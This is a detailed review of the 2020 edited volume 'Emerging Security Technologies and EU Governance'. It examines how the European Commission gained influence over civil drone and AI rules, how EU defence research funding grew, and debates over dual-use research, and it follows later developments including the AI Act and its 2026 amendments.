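# Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance (2020), edited by Antonio Calcara, Raluca Csernatoni and Chantal Lavallée

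## The book and its account of governance

*Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance* is an academic book about how the European Union governs technologies that matter for security, including drones, artificial intelligence (AI), cyber tools and some kinds of brain research. Routledge published it in 2020. Sixteen scholars, most of them political scientists, wrote its introduction, thirteen chapters and conclusion.

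The three editors were among the sixteen contributors. Antonio Calcara was then a postdoctoral researcher at LUISS University in Rome, where he had written a thesis on arms procurement. Raluca Csernatoni taught at the Institute for European Studies in Brussels and was a visiting researcher at the think tank Carnegie Europe. Chantal Lavallée had moved from the same Brussels institute to the Royal Military College Saint-Jean in Canada, after two years of research on the European Commission's dealings with the drone sector. They told the blog Europe of Knowledge that they first met at a conference in Barcelona in September 2017, although all three worked at the institute that year. In 2018 they tested their ideas at a panel in Brussels and a workshop on dual-use technologies in Groningen, and they finished the project in a series of meetings in 2019.

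Every chapter follows the same plan. The author describes what the EU has done in one field and the theory that guides the analysis, then identifies the actors, their tools and their relations, and finally assesses the difficulties.

| Chapters | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | EU funding of defence and security research | Calcara; Fiott; Martins and Ahmad |
| 4–5 | Surveillance drones; trade in cyber-surveillance tools | Longuet; Vila Seoane |
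| 6–8 | Cybersecurity, cyber defence, EU diplomacy on Twitter | Barrinha; Deschaux-Dutard; Manor |
| 9 | Border technology | Binder |
| 10–12 | Research open to harmful use | Rychnovská; Ulnicane; Farrand |
| 13 | "Smart governance" of civil drones and AI | Csernatoni and Lavallée |
| Conclusion | Assessment and comparison with North America | Bracken-Roche |

### Who holds power over security in the EU

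Several bodies share control of EU security policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and manages the common budget. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt most of those laws. In foreign policy and defence, national governments decide, usually by unanimity, and the Commission and Parliament have much less say. Scholars call decisions made by agreement among governments intergovernmental and those made by common institutions supranational. The European Defence Agency (EDA), through which governments have cooperated on military equipment and research since 2004, is intergovernmental. Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence is supranational.

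The European Commission is responsible for drones as aircraft sold in the single market, while national governments are responsible for them as military equipment. Much of the book is about how officials act where these responsibilities overlap.

The legal limits may not fully explain the EU's role. Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker, in *The European Union's missing voice*, ask why member states have mostly pursued rules for military AI in forums outside the EU. They doubt that the usual explanation, the EU's limited legal power over defence, is enough, because the EU gave Ukraine robust support after Russia's 2022 invasion and has taken part in other arms control forums. If they are right, what governments want from the EU matters at least as much as the treaties.

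### The case for joining three fields

Calcara and colleagues argue that most scholars in their own field, international relations, treat technology only as a cause of other things. These scholars might use a new weapon to explain a shift in the balance of power, for example, but leave out how people came to design, pay for and regulate that weapon. Scholars in Science and Technology Studies (STS) treat technologies as products of social and political choices and look for the interests behind those choices, but they have seldom done sustained work on international security or the EU. Specialists in European studies have mostly debated why integration happens and what kind of power the EU is, and have paid little attention to disputes over the technical rules and ethics of security technology.

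Each field has something the others lack, and the editors propose to join them through the concept of governance. A researcher who asks who steers a technology, and how, has to look at power between states, the choices built into the technology and the workings of the EU.

The complaint is fair as a generalisation, though the editors themselves cite exceptions, including earlier work on Europe's civil security market and on civil drones. It is less certain that governance can connect the fields. Under the common chapter plan, authors cover actors, tools and relations, but they need not examine how engineers build a drone or train an algorithm, which is where an STS scholar might well start. The editors later conceded part of this, telling Europe of Knowledge that connecting the fields rigorously still needed more conceptual work.

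Some of that work followed. *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* (Csernatoni and Martins, 2023) lists the book among the studies through which international relations scholars have taken up STS. Csernatoni co-edited the book and Martins co-wrote its third chapter, so the citation is better evidence of a continuing research programme than of influence on outsiders. *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?* (Mawdsley and Martins, 2025) applies to European defence the STS concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a desirable future that technology should bring about. It traces some of the current disagreement over rearmament to competing imaginaries.

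### What counts as governance

Government, as the editors use the word, means a central authority that regulates from the top down. Political scientists began to speak of governance in the late 1970s, when they saw authority spreading outwards. States were contracting out services, drawing on outside experts and interest groups, and entering partnerships with firms. For their own definition Calcara and colleagues go to a 2004 article by Mark Webber and four co-authors. It has five elements:

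- several separate authorities manage and regulate an issue in a coordinated way;
- both public and private actors intervene;
- the arrangements may be formal or informal;
- discourse, norms and practices give them their structure;
- the activity is "purposefully directed towards particular policy outcomes".

Critics of the term "governance" object to its neoliberal implications. Some prefer Michel Foucault's "governmentality", which refers to the organised practices, ways of thinking and techniques through which a society governs its members. In the case of airport face scanners, a student of governance would ask which ministries, agencies and manufacturers settled the rules for them, while a student of governmentality would ask how passengers came to regard the scanners as normal and what they now do differently because of them. The editors think both concepts concern how anyone steers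 a modern society, and they leave room for both. The fourth element of the definition, on discourse and norms, accommodates the Foucauldian contributors.

The definition is very wide, which is odd given that the editors have just complained that political scientists made the word less precise by overusing it. Almost every EU policy involves several authorities, some companies and much informal contact. Only the requirements of coordination and purpose exclude much. They would rule out a ministry buying a weapon from a national supplier without consulting anyone else, and they would also rule out unplanned changes, such as the effect of smartphone sales on the price of sensors and batteries used in other machines.

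Applied strictly, though, the definition's requirements would exclude parts of the book. Deschaux-Dutard's chapter 7 examines how fragmented EU cyber defence is, and Farrand's chapter 12 covers a technology whose security risks hardly anyone yet regulates. The definition is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a test of what counts as governance.

### Emerging, disruptive, sustaining and dual-use

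Calcara and colleagues follow the business scholar Clayton Christensen in defining a disruptive technology as one that displaces an established technology and creates a new industry and market. Their example is email, which displaced letter-writing. A sustaining technology incrementally improves an existing one, as when engineers give an existing type of drone more autonomy. An emerging technology has uses and effects that are still developing and could change existing arrangements, though the technology itself may not be new. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. One technology can fit several of these categories, because they cover its effect on a market, how settled its uses are, and who can use it.

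Drones and AI are not emerging technologies in the everyday sense, since engineers developed drones over the twentieth century and AI as a scientific field dates from the 1950s. Both meet the editors' definition because people keep finding new applications for them and nobody knows their full effect on society. The definition's drawback is that it gives no point at which a technology stops emerging. The editors also observe that the label generally comes from stakeholders, some of whom are looking for investment or a budget.

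AI is also hard to compare with earlier technologies. In 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared it to electricity, an "enabling" technology that people use almost everywhere. The editors accept that AI is broad in this way but find the comparison unhelpful for war. When electricity powers a missile launcher, an officer still decides whether to fire, whereas AI could make some of those decisions. This difference limits the analogy but does not refute it, because Horowitz's point about breadth still holds.

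The meaning of "disruptive" varies the most of the four terms, even within the book. Farrand uses the word for unforeseen and even transformative changes to society and the economy, and expressly excludes the sense in which one business model replaces another. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Disruptive Technologies in Security and Defence*, defence specialists generally use it for technologies that bring radical change, even a revolution, in military affairs. Csernatoni and Martins argue that merely claiming disruption can help bring about the future the claim describes. Funding is one way this could happen. The European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research and development, sets aside between 4 and 8 per cent of its budget for disruptive technologies and similar breakthroughs.

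Attitudes to "dual-use" technology have changed more than the term's meaning. During the Cold War, Western governments saw dual-use goods as a nuisance because a hostile state could buy military technology under the pretence of civilian use. By the end of the Cold War, defence budgets were tight, and dual-use research had become attractive because one programme could serve both the armed forces and industry. The term's ambiguity is also politically useful. In *Tracing Military AI in the EU*, Lingevicius argues that the EU emphasises the civilian side of AI and downplays the military side, which leaves it room to manoeuvre while its military activity grows.

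### Dual-use in a working laboratory: the Human Brain Project

In chapter 11, Inga Ulnicane examines dual use in the Human Brain Project, one of the largest research projects the EU has ever funded. The project was planned to run from 2013 to 2023, with about €400 million of EU money and more than 500 scientists and engineers in some 20 countries. Its work ranged from brain simulation and medical data to computers and robots modelled on the nervous system. Such research may help people with neurological disease, but it may also help interrogators, intelligence analysts and designers of autonomous weapons.

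Projects funded under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020, had to keep "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The American brain initiative had no such restriction, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded part of it for explicitly military ends. However, Commission guidance allows military partners to take part in EU projects, and allows work on generic technologies that would also suit an army, provided that the research itself has a clear civil focus. By the mid-1990s, the Commission had already recognised that half the projects in its civilian programmes had a strong dual-use dimension.

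Applicants had to complete an ethics checklist. One question asked about misuse for unethical purposes in general, and another asked about dual-use, which EU export law defines as goods, software and technology that normally serve civilian purposes but may have military applications or contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Ulnicane sees two weaknesses in that definition. First, scientists at an early stage of basic research have no goods or software to declare, so they are likely to think the question doesn't apply to them. Second, it divides all uses into civilian and military, although a police force or a political party might also use brain research to do harm.

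The project's Ethics and Society team spent several years developing an alternative. They used Responsible Research and Innovation, a method in which researchers consider the social effects of their work while they can still change it. The team wrote reports on current and likely applications, then examined the terminology and the gaps in existing rules, and consulted specialists and citizens through workshops, webinars and online surveys. Their recommendations, published in December 2018, replaced the distinction between civilian and military research with the term "dual-use research of concern". The term covers work with political, security, intelligence or military uses that could threaten people's peace, health or safety, and work that researchers pursue without responsible regard to such uses. The team asked the project to consider under what conditions it should work with institutions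 that take military funding. They also asked the EU to create an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential uses of these kinds.

The project's governing bodies approved the document and set up a working group to carry it out. Ulnicane helped to develop the document and co-chaired the group, so she writes as an insider. She does not report that anyone changed or dropped any research as a result. She also foresees that research groups may have trouble keeping civil-only money from the EU's research programme apart from military money from the European Defence Fund when one laboratory receives both.

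### Bird flu and artificial limbs

In chapter 10, Dagmar Rychnovská shows that the export-law definition of dual-use items reaches further than its drafters probably intended. After a team in the Netherlands altered the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, Dutch authorities and courts treated the resulting journal article as a dual-use item and decided that the scientists needed an export licence to publish it. She argues that such rules make researchers security experts on their own work and move the debate about danger from public view to ethics boards.

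Rychnovská's argument is in tension with Ulnicane's. Ulnicane wants scientists to consider more kinds of harm, and sooner, while Rychnovská warns that applying a single security frame to very different kinds of research may suppress wider discussion. The Human Brain Project's consultations with citizens partly address that worry, but the oversight body its ethics team proposed does not, since it would be one more expert committee.

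In chapter 12, Benjamin Farrand discusses neuroprosthetics, artificial limbs or organs that connect to a patient's nerves or muscles. EU law regulates them as medical devices and protects their data and designs, but it barely covers wider dangers, such as an attack on the link between brain and machine, which remain speculative. Lawmakers know too little about a new technology to regulate it early, but it becomes hard to change if they wait. Farrand therefore recommends "experimentalist" governance, in which scientists, officials, companies and patients' groups try out rules and revise them as they learn. He hopes this can happen within Responsible Research and Innovation. However, of the two EU-funded limb projects he looked at, one had no mention of security in any of its work packages and the other did not discuss it explicitly, because both were still trying to get the limb to work.

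## How the Commission gained a leading role over civil drones and AI

In the late 2000s, as civil drones were coming onto the market, the European Commission faced the problem that Farrand describes. Its officials knew little about drones and had no power to regulate most of them. In chapter 13, Csernatoni and Lavallée argue that the Commission got around both difficulties by consulting people who knew more, and that it later took a similar approach to AI.

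### The argument

Their theory comes mainly from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He described areas of social life as "fields", in which participants compete for position and for the right to decide what counts as legitimate. They compete with several kinds of "capital", of which money is only one. Applied to EU technology policy, the argument has four premises:

1. A new policy area is a field in Bourdieu's sense. Governments, EU bodies, companies and armed forces compete to define it.
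2. Expert knowledge is a form of capital in that field.
3. The Commission gathered this knowledge by organising consultations, which also put it at the centre of the expert networks.
4. The Commission could turn the knowledge into policy, because it already had power over the single market and officials practised in writing rules for it.

The Commission could therefore set the agenda for both drones and AI. Csernatoni and Lavallée call this "smart governance", a term they take from Helmut Willke. They use it to mean policy-making that draws on the knowledge of experts and users and consults interested parties.

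The fourth premise probably explains more of the Commission's lead than they allow. The European Defence Agency could not propose laws, but it would have been a strong candidate to lead on drones if knowledge alone had decided who led. By 2012 it had funded several projects on flying drones safely among other aircraft, while the EU's own research programme had funded little on that subject.

### Drones: from 27 sets of rules to one

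Under the EU aviation law of 2008, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was responsible for civil drones above 150 kg and national authorities for lighter ones. Governments remained responsible for drones on military, customs or police work, whatever their weight. A company that wanted to inspect power lines with a 5 kg drone therefore applied to its national authority, and needed permission from a second authority if the lines crossed a border.

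In October 2009 the Commission held a hearing on light unmanned aircraft, which concluded that drones were a new kind of aviation and needed their own rules. In June 2011, at the Paris Air Show, the Commission's industry and transport departments launched a larger consultation, the Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Panel. It consisted mainly of five workshops between July 2011 and February 2012, on the market, air traffic, safety, effects on society, and research.

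The European Commission reported the results in a staff paper, *Towards a European strategy for the development of civil applications* (2012), which put attendance at more than 800. Participants complained that the 150 kg threshold produced one set of rules for heavy drones and 27 for light ones, although no more than ten member states had published rules for light ones. They also concluded that none of Europe's regulatory bodies could do the work alone, and they asked the Commission to lead. Csernatoni and Lavallée quote this conclusion as a sign of how the Commission used expertise to legitimise its role. The staff paper is unusually frank evidence for their view, since it recommended a steering group partly because the group would let the Commission "gather the necessary expertise under an overarching process".

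The Commission had already set that group up in July 2012, two months before it published the recommendation. UAS Vision's *Towards a European Strategy for the Development of Civil Applications of RPAS* explains that internal approval of the paper had dragged on through the summer and officials did not want to lose time.

The steering group delivered a roadmap in June 2013. That December, national leaders at an EU summit called for drones to enter civil airspace gradually from 2016. The Commission published its strategy, *A new era for aviation*, in April 2014. It called the 150 kg limit "an arbitrary cut off point" and proposed to reconsider it. It also promised to examine privacy, security and liability, but presented the strategy as an answer to industry's call to remove barriers.

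Yearly conferences followed in Riga (2015), Warsaw, Helsinki and Amsterdam. Each produced a non-binding declaration that supplied principles and definitions for the law then in preparation. The Commission had announced that law in its aviation strategy of December 2015, and in 2017 its transport department formed an expert group to help with the detailed rules. In July 2018 Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2018/1139, which removed the weight threshold. Aviation News Online's *EU adopts revised aviation safety regulation and rules for civil drones* called these the first EU-wide rules for civil drones of all sizes. In 2019 the Commission adopted two regulations containing the detailed rules, one on how manufacturers build and sell drones and the other on how people fly them.

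EU rules now cover the 5 kg drone. They sort flights by risk into three categories, called open, specific and certified. A flight is "open" if the pilot keeps the drone in sight, below 120 metres and well away from people and built-up areas, and the company then needs no prior authorisation. A flight over a town or out of the pilot's sight is normally "specific", and the company usually has to apply to a national authority. "Certified" flights are the riskiest, such as those carrying passengers. National governments still decide where drones may not fly, so they keep some control despite the Commission's leading role.

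EU research funding helped create the drone sector that the Commission then regulated. The EU had funded drone projects since 1998 and had spent more than €415 million on them by the end of 2018. Csernatoni and Lavallée also list €44 million for work on integrating drones into air traffic, most of it for industrial research.

### AI: from expert advice to voluntary ethics

The Commission had no equivalent of the 150 kg rule to remove in AI, and it had funded robotics and related research since 2004. Between 2007 and 2013 it supported more than 80 projects on robotics and cognitive systems. It put about €1.1 billion into AI-related research from 2014 to 2017 and planned another €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. The chapter also gives a figure of €20 billion for the later period, but that includes company money, so it is not a good measure of the Commission's own effort. One project, AI4EU, received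 €20 million to build a shared platform of algorithms, data and tools. It started in January 2019 with 79 research centres in 21 countries.

In April 2018 the Commission published a communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which aimed to develop and spread the technology, prepare for its social and economic effects, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The Commission wrote it itself, though Csernatoni and Lavallée attribute it to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed later that year. The slip matters for their argument because the Commission had settled the outline of its policy before it gathered these particular experts.

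The group had 52 members from universities, civil society and, "above all", industry. It also steered the European AI Alliance, a forum of more than 3,000 citizens and organisations. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 defined "trustworthy" AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Developers were to keep humans in control, protect privacy, treat people fairly, explain how their systems work and accept responsibility for the results. In June 2019 the group added 33 policy and investment recommendations covering skills, data, funding and regulation. For the rest of the year, companies, research institutes and public authorities tried out the group's checklist for applying the guidelines.

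All of this was voluntary. The hope was that customers would prefer European AI to American or Chinese products because they could trust it, and that other countries would copy the standards. Csernatoni and Lavallée point to the worldwide effect of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The comparison is weak, because companies face heavy fines for breaking the privacy law but faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Csernatoni and Lavallée were unsure whether putting ethics first would set global standards or whether too many rules would stifle innovation.

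### Did consultation cause the leadership?

Csernatoni and Lavallée worked mostly from documents, many of them the Commission's own. An institution that wants a larger role has an incentive to record that others asked it to take one. Lavallée also had direct knowledge of the drone sector. CORDIS's *The European Commission in Drone Community*, the official summary of her EU-funded project, reports that she spent two years in Brussels, where she did extensive fieldwork and met the people involved. In that project, she also concluded that the Commission had a decisive effect on the industry. But the chapter quotes no interviews, so readers cannot compare the Commission's account with the recollections of national officials or manufacturers.

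The choice of cases is a bigger difficulty. The authors picked drones and AI because the Commission had been "particularly energetic" in both. Two successes cannot show that consultation produces leadership, because they leave out any technology on which the Commission consulted widely but did not gain a leading role. Military AI may be such a case. The Commission had plenty of AI expertise by 2020, but Javadi and colleagues found that governments mostly discussed rules for military AI in forums outside the EU.

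Governments' own wishes could also explain much of the drone case. National aviation authorities joined industry in asking for help with the rules, and the 2013 summit, which the chapter leaves out, endorsed the goal before the Commission published its strategy. Governments then voted in the Council to give up their control of light drones. Csernatoni and Lavallée could still be right, since the Commission's workshops may have helped to persuade those governments, but their evidence fits the more modest claim that consultation let the Commission frame the problem and have a solution ready once governments wanted one.

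### Whose expertise counted

Csernatoni and Lavallée describe the consultations as broad and inclusive. But in the book's introduction, they and Calcara write that the EU's technology expert groups, including those on drones and AI, meet "behind closed doors and by invitation".

Both descriptions fit parts of the drone case. A European Commission document calls the five workshops of 2011 and 2012 public, and the staff paper lists non-governmental organisations and citizens among those who could take part. The steering group that wrote the roadmap was much narrower. Its twelve members included aviation regulators, the defence and space agencies, industry associations, research institutes and a pilots' association, but no privacy regulator or civil liberties group. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch complained at the time, in *EU Commission wants drones flying in European skies by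 2016*, that the staff paper mentioned ethical and political concerns briefly and otherwise treated drones as a technical exercise. One workshop dealt with privacy and concluded that existing data protection law was enough for commercial drones, while admitting that the law did not cover police and border surveillance flights.

Ciara Bracken-Roche, who wrote the book's conclusion, is far more suspicious of expert consultation. She studied Canadian drone policy through interviews and documents obtained under access-to-information law. In 2012 and 2016, the two years for which she gives figures, companies held over 60 per cent of the seats in the government working group that developed the rules, and officials and the military held the rest. The federal privacy commissioner's office and national civil liberties organisations asked for a larger part, but the group never invited them, and they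 had to comment on drafts along with the general public. People also moved between jobs in government, the military and industry, which made it harder for anyone else to be heard.

Bracken-Roche also uses Bourdieu but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Csernatoni and Lavallée argue that expertise allowed a public institution to lead, whereas she argues that it gave officials and companies a respectable reason to leave other people out, a practice she calls a "bureaucratic politics of exclusion".

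She finds similar politics in the choice of words. Canadian industry disliked "drone" because of its military associations, and the Wi-Fi password for journalists at a 2013 trade conference was "DONTSAYDRONE". The Commission preferred "remotely piloted aircraft systems" at the time. It explained this on technical grounds, saying that a pilot is always responsible for the flight, but also noted that military use made citizens uneasy.

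Yet Bracken-Roche calls chapter 13 "a good counterpoint" to her findings. She thinks that the EU, as a supranational body, might balance conflicting interests better than a national government can. She later writes that technocratic governance dominates the field in both the EU and Canada, and she does not reconcile the two statements. How the EU compares depends largely on which European body one sets beside the Canadian working group. The workshops were clearly more open, but the steering group's job was closer to that of the Canadian group, and its membership looks rather similar too. The AI expert group was somewhere between the two in openness, since it included civil society but industry held the strongest position.

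### Drone rules since 2020

The evidence on drones mostly suggests that regulation helps innovation. In France the number of approved operators rose from 86 in December 2012 to more than 400 in February 2014, after the country's first drone rules took effect. The Commission chose this example to support its own proposal, so it calls for some caution. But one of Bracken-Roche's industry interviewees also said that business boomed every time Canada released new regulations. It makes sense that a general rule opens the market where the law otherwise requires individual permission for a flight.

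Progress beyond that has been slower. The Commission wanted drones to join ordinary air traffic gradually from 2016, and by 2017 it had a blueprint for "U-space", a traffic management system for drones. In 2026 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, was proposing a reduced version for areas with few drones. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a "U-space light" category* describes this as a way to help governments set up such airspace. The Commission and EASA have also worked to different timetables. *Conflicting visions around technology integration* (Nawaz, 2023) compares the Commission's 2022 drone strategy, which looks to 2030, with EASA's plan for approving AI in aviation, which runs past 2050. Drones increasingly depend on AI, so the first timetable depends on the second. This mismatch does not fit well with the idea that one institution steers the whole field.

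Security is now a reason for EU action, alongside market growth. In February 2026 the Commission published an action plan which said that recent incidents had shown the limits of the existing rules (DroneLife, 2026). EASA followed in June with a draft that would lower the weight at which registration and training become compulsory from 250 grams to 100. According to DroneXL (2026), the change would cover nearly every camera drone in Europe, and EASA discussed the text with industry at a workshop before revising it. In late September the French drone writer Fred (2026), in *Réglementation européenne*, still described the changes as proposals.

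### The AI Act

Voluntary ethics did not become the world standard, and the EU itself soon moved on to binding law. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans. The expert group influenced the Act, whose preamble refers to the principles in the group's 2019 guidelines. *Drone Regulation and AI Law* explains that drones fall under both EU drone rules, which permit autonomous flight but don't deal with AI directly, and general AI law, which doesn't mention drones.

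The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to farmers and to an army, the Act can govern the civilian product but not the army's use of it. Csernatoni and Lavallée had already warned that rules for civil use would leave the dual-use problem unsolved.

The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery.

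The high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone, so the delay is weak evidence that the rules were stifling innovation, though its supporters could cite it as proof. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a more practical reason for the delay: companies were still waiting for technical standards and guidelines on how to comply.

Csernatoni has become more pessimistic since 2020, when she and Lavallée presented the Commission as a likely ethical reference point for the world. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) still described the EU as seeking to set a "gold standard", but amid rival states, powerful companies and fragmented international rules. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter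 of norms. She called for more investment, European digital infrastructure and regulation of dual-use AI.

The delay, which the Commission proposed six months after she published that warning, partly bears her out. The 2026 amendments loosened the law and gave companies more time to comply, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also added new prohibitions and gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

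## How EU funding and surveillance technology crossed from civil to military use

EU research money helped build the civil drone industry, but before 2015 the EU budget paid for no openly military research. By 2021 the EU had a defence fund of almost €8 billion. Chapters 1 to 4 and chapter 9 explain how this happened, and how surveillance tools spread among armies, police forces and border guards.

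### How Parliament opened the budget

In July 2013 the Commission said it intended to fund defence research. The plan stalled because some governments had concerns and the Commission's leaders at the time had little interest in it. Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence revived it in autumn 2014, when Michael Gahler, a German member, wrote an amendment that put a "Pilot Project" into the EU's 2015 budget. The €1.4 million went to three projects: a swarm of unmanned sensors, a system for working out what is happening inside a building, and a standard for helping drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. Calcara, who recounts this in chapter 1, calls the Pilot Project the first direct EU funding of defence-related research, and much larger sums followed.

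| Programme | Period | EU money |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Project | 2015 budget | €1.4 million |
| Preparatory Action on Defence Research | 2017–2019 | €90 million |
| Defence Industrial Development Programme | 2019–2020 | €500 million |
| European Defence Fund, as the Commission proposed it | 2021–2027 | €13 billion |
| European Defence Fund, as adopted | 2021–2027 | just under €8 billion |

Calcara dates the approval of the European Defence Fund (EDF) to February 2019, but the agreement reached then left the fund's budget undecided. The final law, Regulation 2021/697, dates from 29 April 2021 and provides nearly 40 per cent less money than the Commission had asked for.

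The intergovernmental European Defence Agency (EDA) and Parliament's subcommittee had both pressed for this money, though they might easily have been rivals. Calcara argues that they formed a "discursive coalition", a set of people in separate institutions who promote a policy with the same arguments. He examined official documents and speeches from 2004, when both bodies began work, to 2018. He also collected press reports and parliamentary proceedings, and interviewed five people from the two bodies. He looked in the texts for claims that the writers treated as too obvious to need defending.

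Calcara found an economic argument and a security one. The economic argument was that no European country could sustain its own arms industry any longer, because the market was becoming global, American competitors were strong and defence budgets were shrinking. In 2006 the EDA warned that European firms were turning into "niche producers working increasingly for US primes", meaning big American contractors. Ten years later, a study for the subcommittee predicted that Europe would become a mere customer of American industry in fifteen years. Calcara sees a tension, since both bodies wanted free competition inside Europe and a preference for European suppliers over American ones.

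The security argument for governments developing military capabilities together was that threats crossed borders and nobody could predict the next one. Claude-France Arnould, who then ran the EDA, thought governments could not agree on which conflicts Europe would face but could agree on what equipment it would need. Because the threats were unknown, no particular event could prove the argument wrong, which made it a convenient basis for policy.

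The two bodies also sent people to the same expert groups. The Commission's Group of Personalities on Security Research, set up in 2004, included four members of Parliament and Javier Solana, the head of the EDA. One of the four, Karl von Wogau, became the subcommittee's first chairman while president of the Kangaroo Group, a club of politicians, business people and academics that lobbied for defence research. Another, Christian Rovsing, owned a company that tested satellite systems and received money from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation programme. In 2016 a new Group of Personalities advised on defence research. Gahler sat on it with the EDA's current and first chief executives and the heads of several defence companies. The EDA later managed both the Pilot Project and the preparatory research programme.

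Calcara documents the shared language and overlapping membership well, but he has less evidence that the arguments changed anyone's mind. He quotes published texts rather than his interviews, and two bodies that both stood to gain from defence research might have made the same case without much coordination. Parliament broke the deadlock with its formal power over the budget. The EDA may not have gained much in the long run. By 2019 the Commission was creating its own department for defence industry and space, which Calcara saw as a possible attempt to sideline the agency.

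### Can a defence fund buy innovation?

In chapter 2, Daniel Fiott asks why the Commission confined the fund to defence when so much of the technology that armies want comes from civil companies. In a 2018 Commission ranking of the 2,500 companies that spent most on research and development, only 51 were aerospace and defence firms, and the highest, Airbus, came 45th. Fiott also cites economists who think the traditional arms industry has reached a plateau, with each generation of equipment costing more and improving less. Norman Augustine, a former US Army official, joked in 1984 that costs were rising so fast that the whole American defence budget would buy only one aircraft by 2054.

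Moving civil research into defence projects is difficult. Suppose a university team develops a better image sensor with money from Horizon 2020, whose rules encourage the team to share its results widely. If a defence company then builds the sensor into a military drone with EDF money, the company can keep its own results private, and a government may classify them. Civil companies fear losing control of their intellectual property in this way, and some fear for their reputation if they work with the military. A chip that works in a car or a hospital scanner may also need technical changes before it can survive a battlefield and meet military security requirements.

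Fiott also objects to the Commission's use of "disruptive" in its proposal for the fund to mean a technology that "can radically change the concepts and conduct of defence affairs". In Christensen's sense, disruptive products start at the cheap end of a market and reach many new customers, as mobile phones did. The Commission set aside €17.5 million for disruptive technologies in 2019 and 2020 and named areas in advance, such as innovative batteries and hyperspectral imaging. Fiott doubts that officials can find real disruption this way. But he also thinks Christensen's kind of disruption could be unwelcome in defence, because cheap and widely available weapons would reach many more governments and armed groups.

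The war in Ukraine has supported both of his points. Drones have caused more casualties there than any other weapon, according to Clapp's 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, *Military drone systems in the EU and global context*. Many of these drones are adapted civilian models, and armed groups in the Middle East and Africa also increasingly use drones.

Fiott nevertheless concludes that a fund confined to defence is not a contradiction. He argues that Europe's defence industry might wither away without money reserved for it, and that the fund can still draw on civil research if the Commission makes the rules on intellectual property compatible. His argument is convincing for high-power directed-energy systems, which have few civilian buyers, but less so for cyber defence and AI, where he himself finds it hard to separate military needs from everyone else's.

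### The "dual-use" label

Defence companies had received EU money well before 2015. The EU's research programme for 2007 to 2013 was the first with a separate security theme, worth €1.4 billion, and Horizon 2020 kept that theme. In chapter 3, Bruno Oliveira Martins and Neven Ahmad explain that the programmes' civil-only rule still allowed dual-use technology, so a defence company could join a consortium to develop, for example, a border surveillance system. The book's editors describe such partnerships as "neither strictly public, nor strictly private". Most of the security money in the 2007 programme went to private security and defence companies and to applied research centres, according to a study for Parliament that Binder cites in chapter 9.

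Martins and Ahmad argue that "dual-use" describes the people and institutions around a technology as much as the technology itself. Their best example is a lead-acid battery that the Dutch navy wanted for its future warships. Nobody planned a civilian version at first, but after a laboratory that did both military and civilian work joined the project, its staff came to see civilian uses for the battery.

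Martins and Ahmad quote the innovation scholar Jordi Molas-Gallart, who warned in 1997 that the "dual-use" label might become a "more palatable" way to support an arms industry that was losing political backing. They think something like this happened in the EU, where dual-use research gave defence companies access to civil budgets and made later spending on defence research easier to justify. The European Defence Agency published a step-by-step guide to help defence companies apply for the EU's regional development money.

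The order of events fits this account, but Martins and Ahmad do not follow any EU project from application to product, so readers cannot tell how many companies gave military work a civilian label and how many really intended to make a civilian product. Calcara's chapter also suggests a limit to the argument, because after seven years of dual-use security research, defence research still had too little support among governments to go ahead, and Parliament had to force a decision.

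### From Afghanistan to Lourdes

In chapter 4, Samuel Longuet compares how French and British officials justify large surveillance drones such as the American-made Reaper, which can stay in the air for more than a day. He draws on military doctrine, officers' articles and parliamentary reports.

Officers in both countries value this endurance because it lets them watch a place continuously instead of photographing it once. They use it for "pattern of life" analysis, in which a drone films a village for tens of hours and analysts learn the inhabitants' routines and treat anyone who departs from them as a suspect. French crews in the Sahel also followed insurgents to their weapons stores.

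Longuet thinks this resemblance to police work is old. In the 1920s the Royal Air Force controlled Iraq partly from the air, and according to a 1920 memorandum, every villager would believe the airman "is actually looking at him". British officers still write about the lessons of that campaign, mostly with approval.

The French air force has also flown its large drones at home. It watched over the Pope's visit to Lourdes in 2008, and one officer valued the flights as mountain practice for crews before they went to Afghanistan. It also monitored anti-globalisation protesters at the G8 summit in Deauville in 2011. A 2017 French Senate report proposed further uses, including searches for missing people and operations against illegal gold mining in French Guiana. Longuet points out that officers who recommend such work have an interest in it, because the air force would keep control of the drones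 and gain a larger role.

Longuet's evidence that military drones came into domestic use is mainly French, and he gives no British equivalent of Lourdes or Deauville. By March 2017, 28 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales owned a drone or could easily get one, but these were small machines that often could not fly for an hour.

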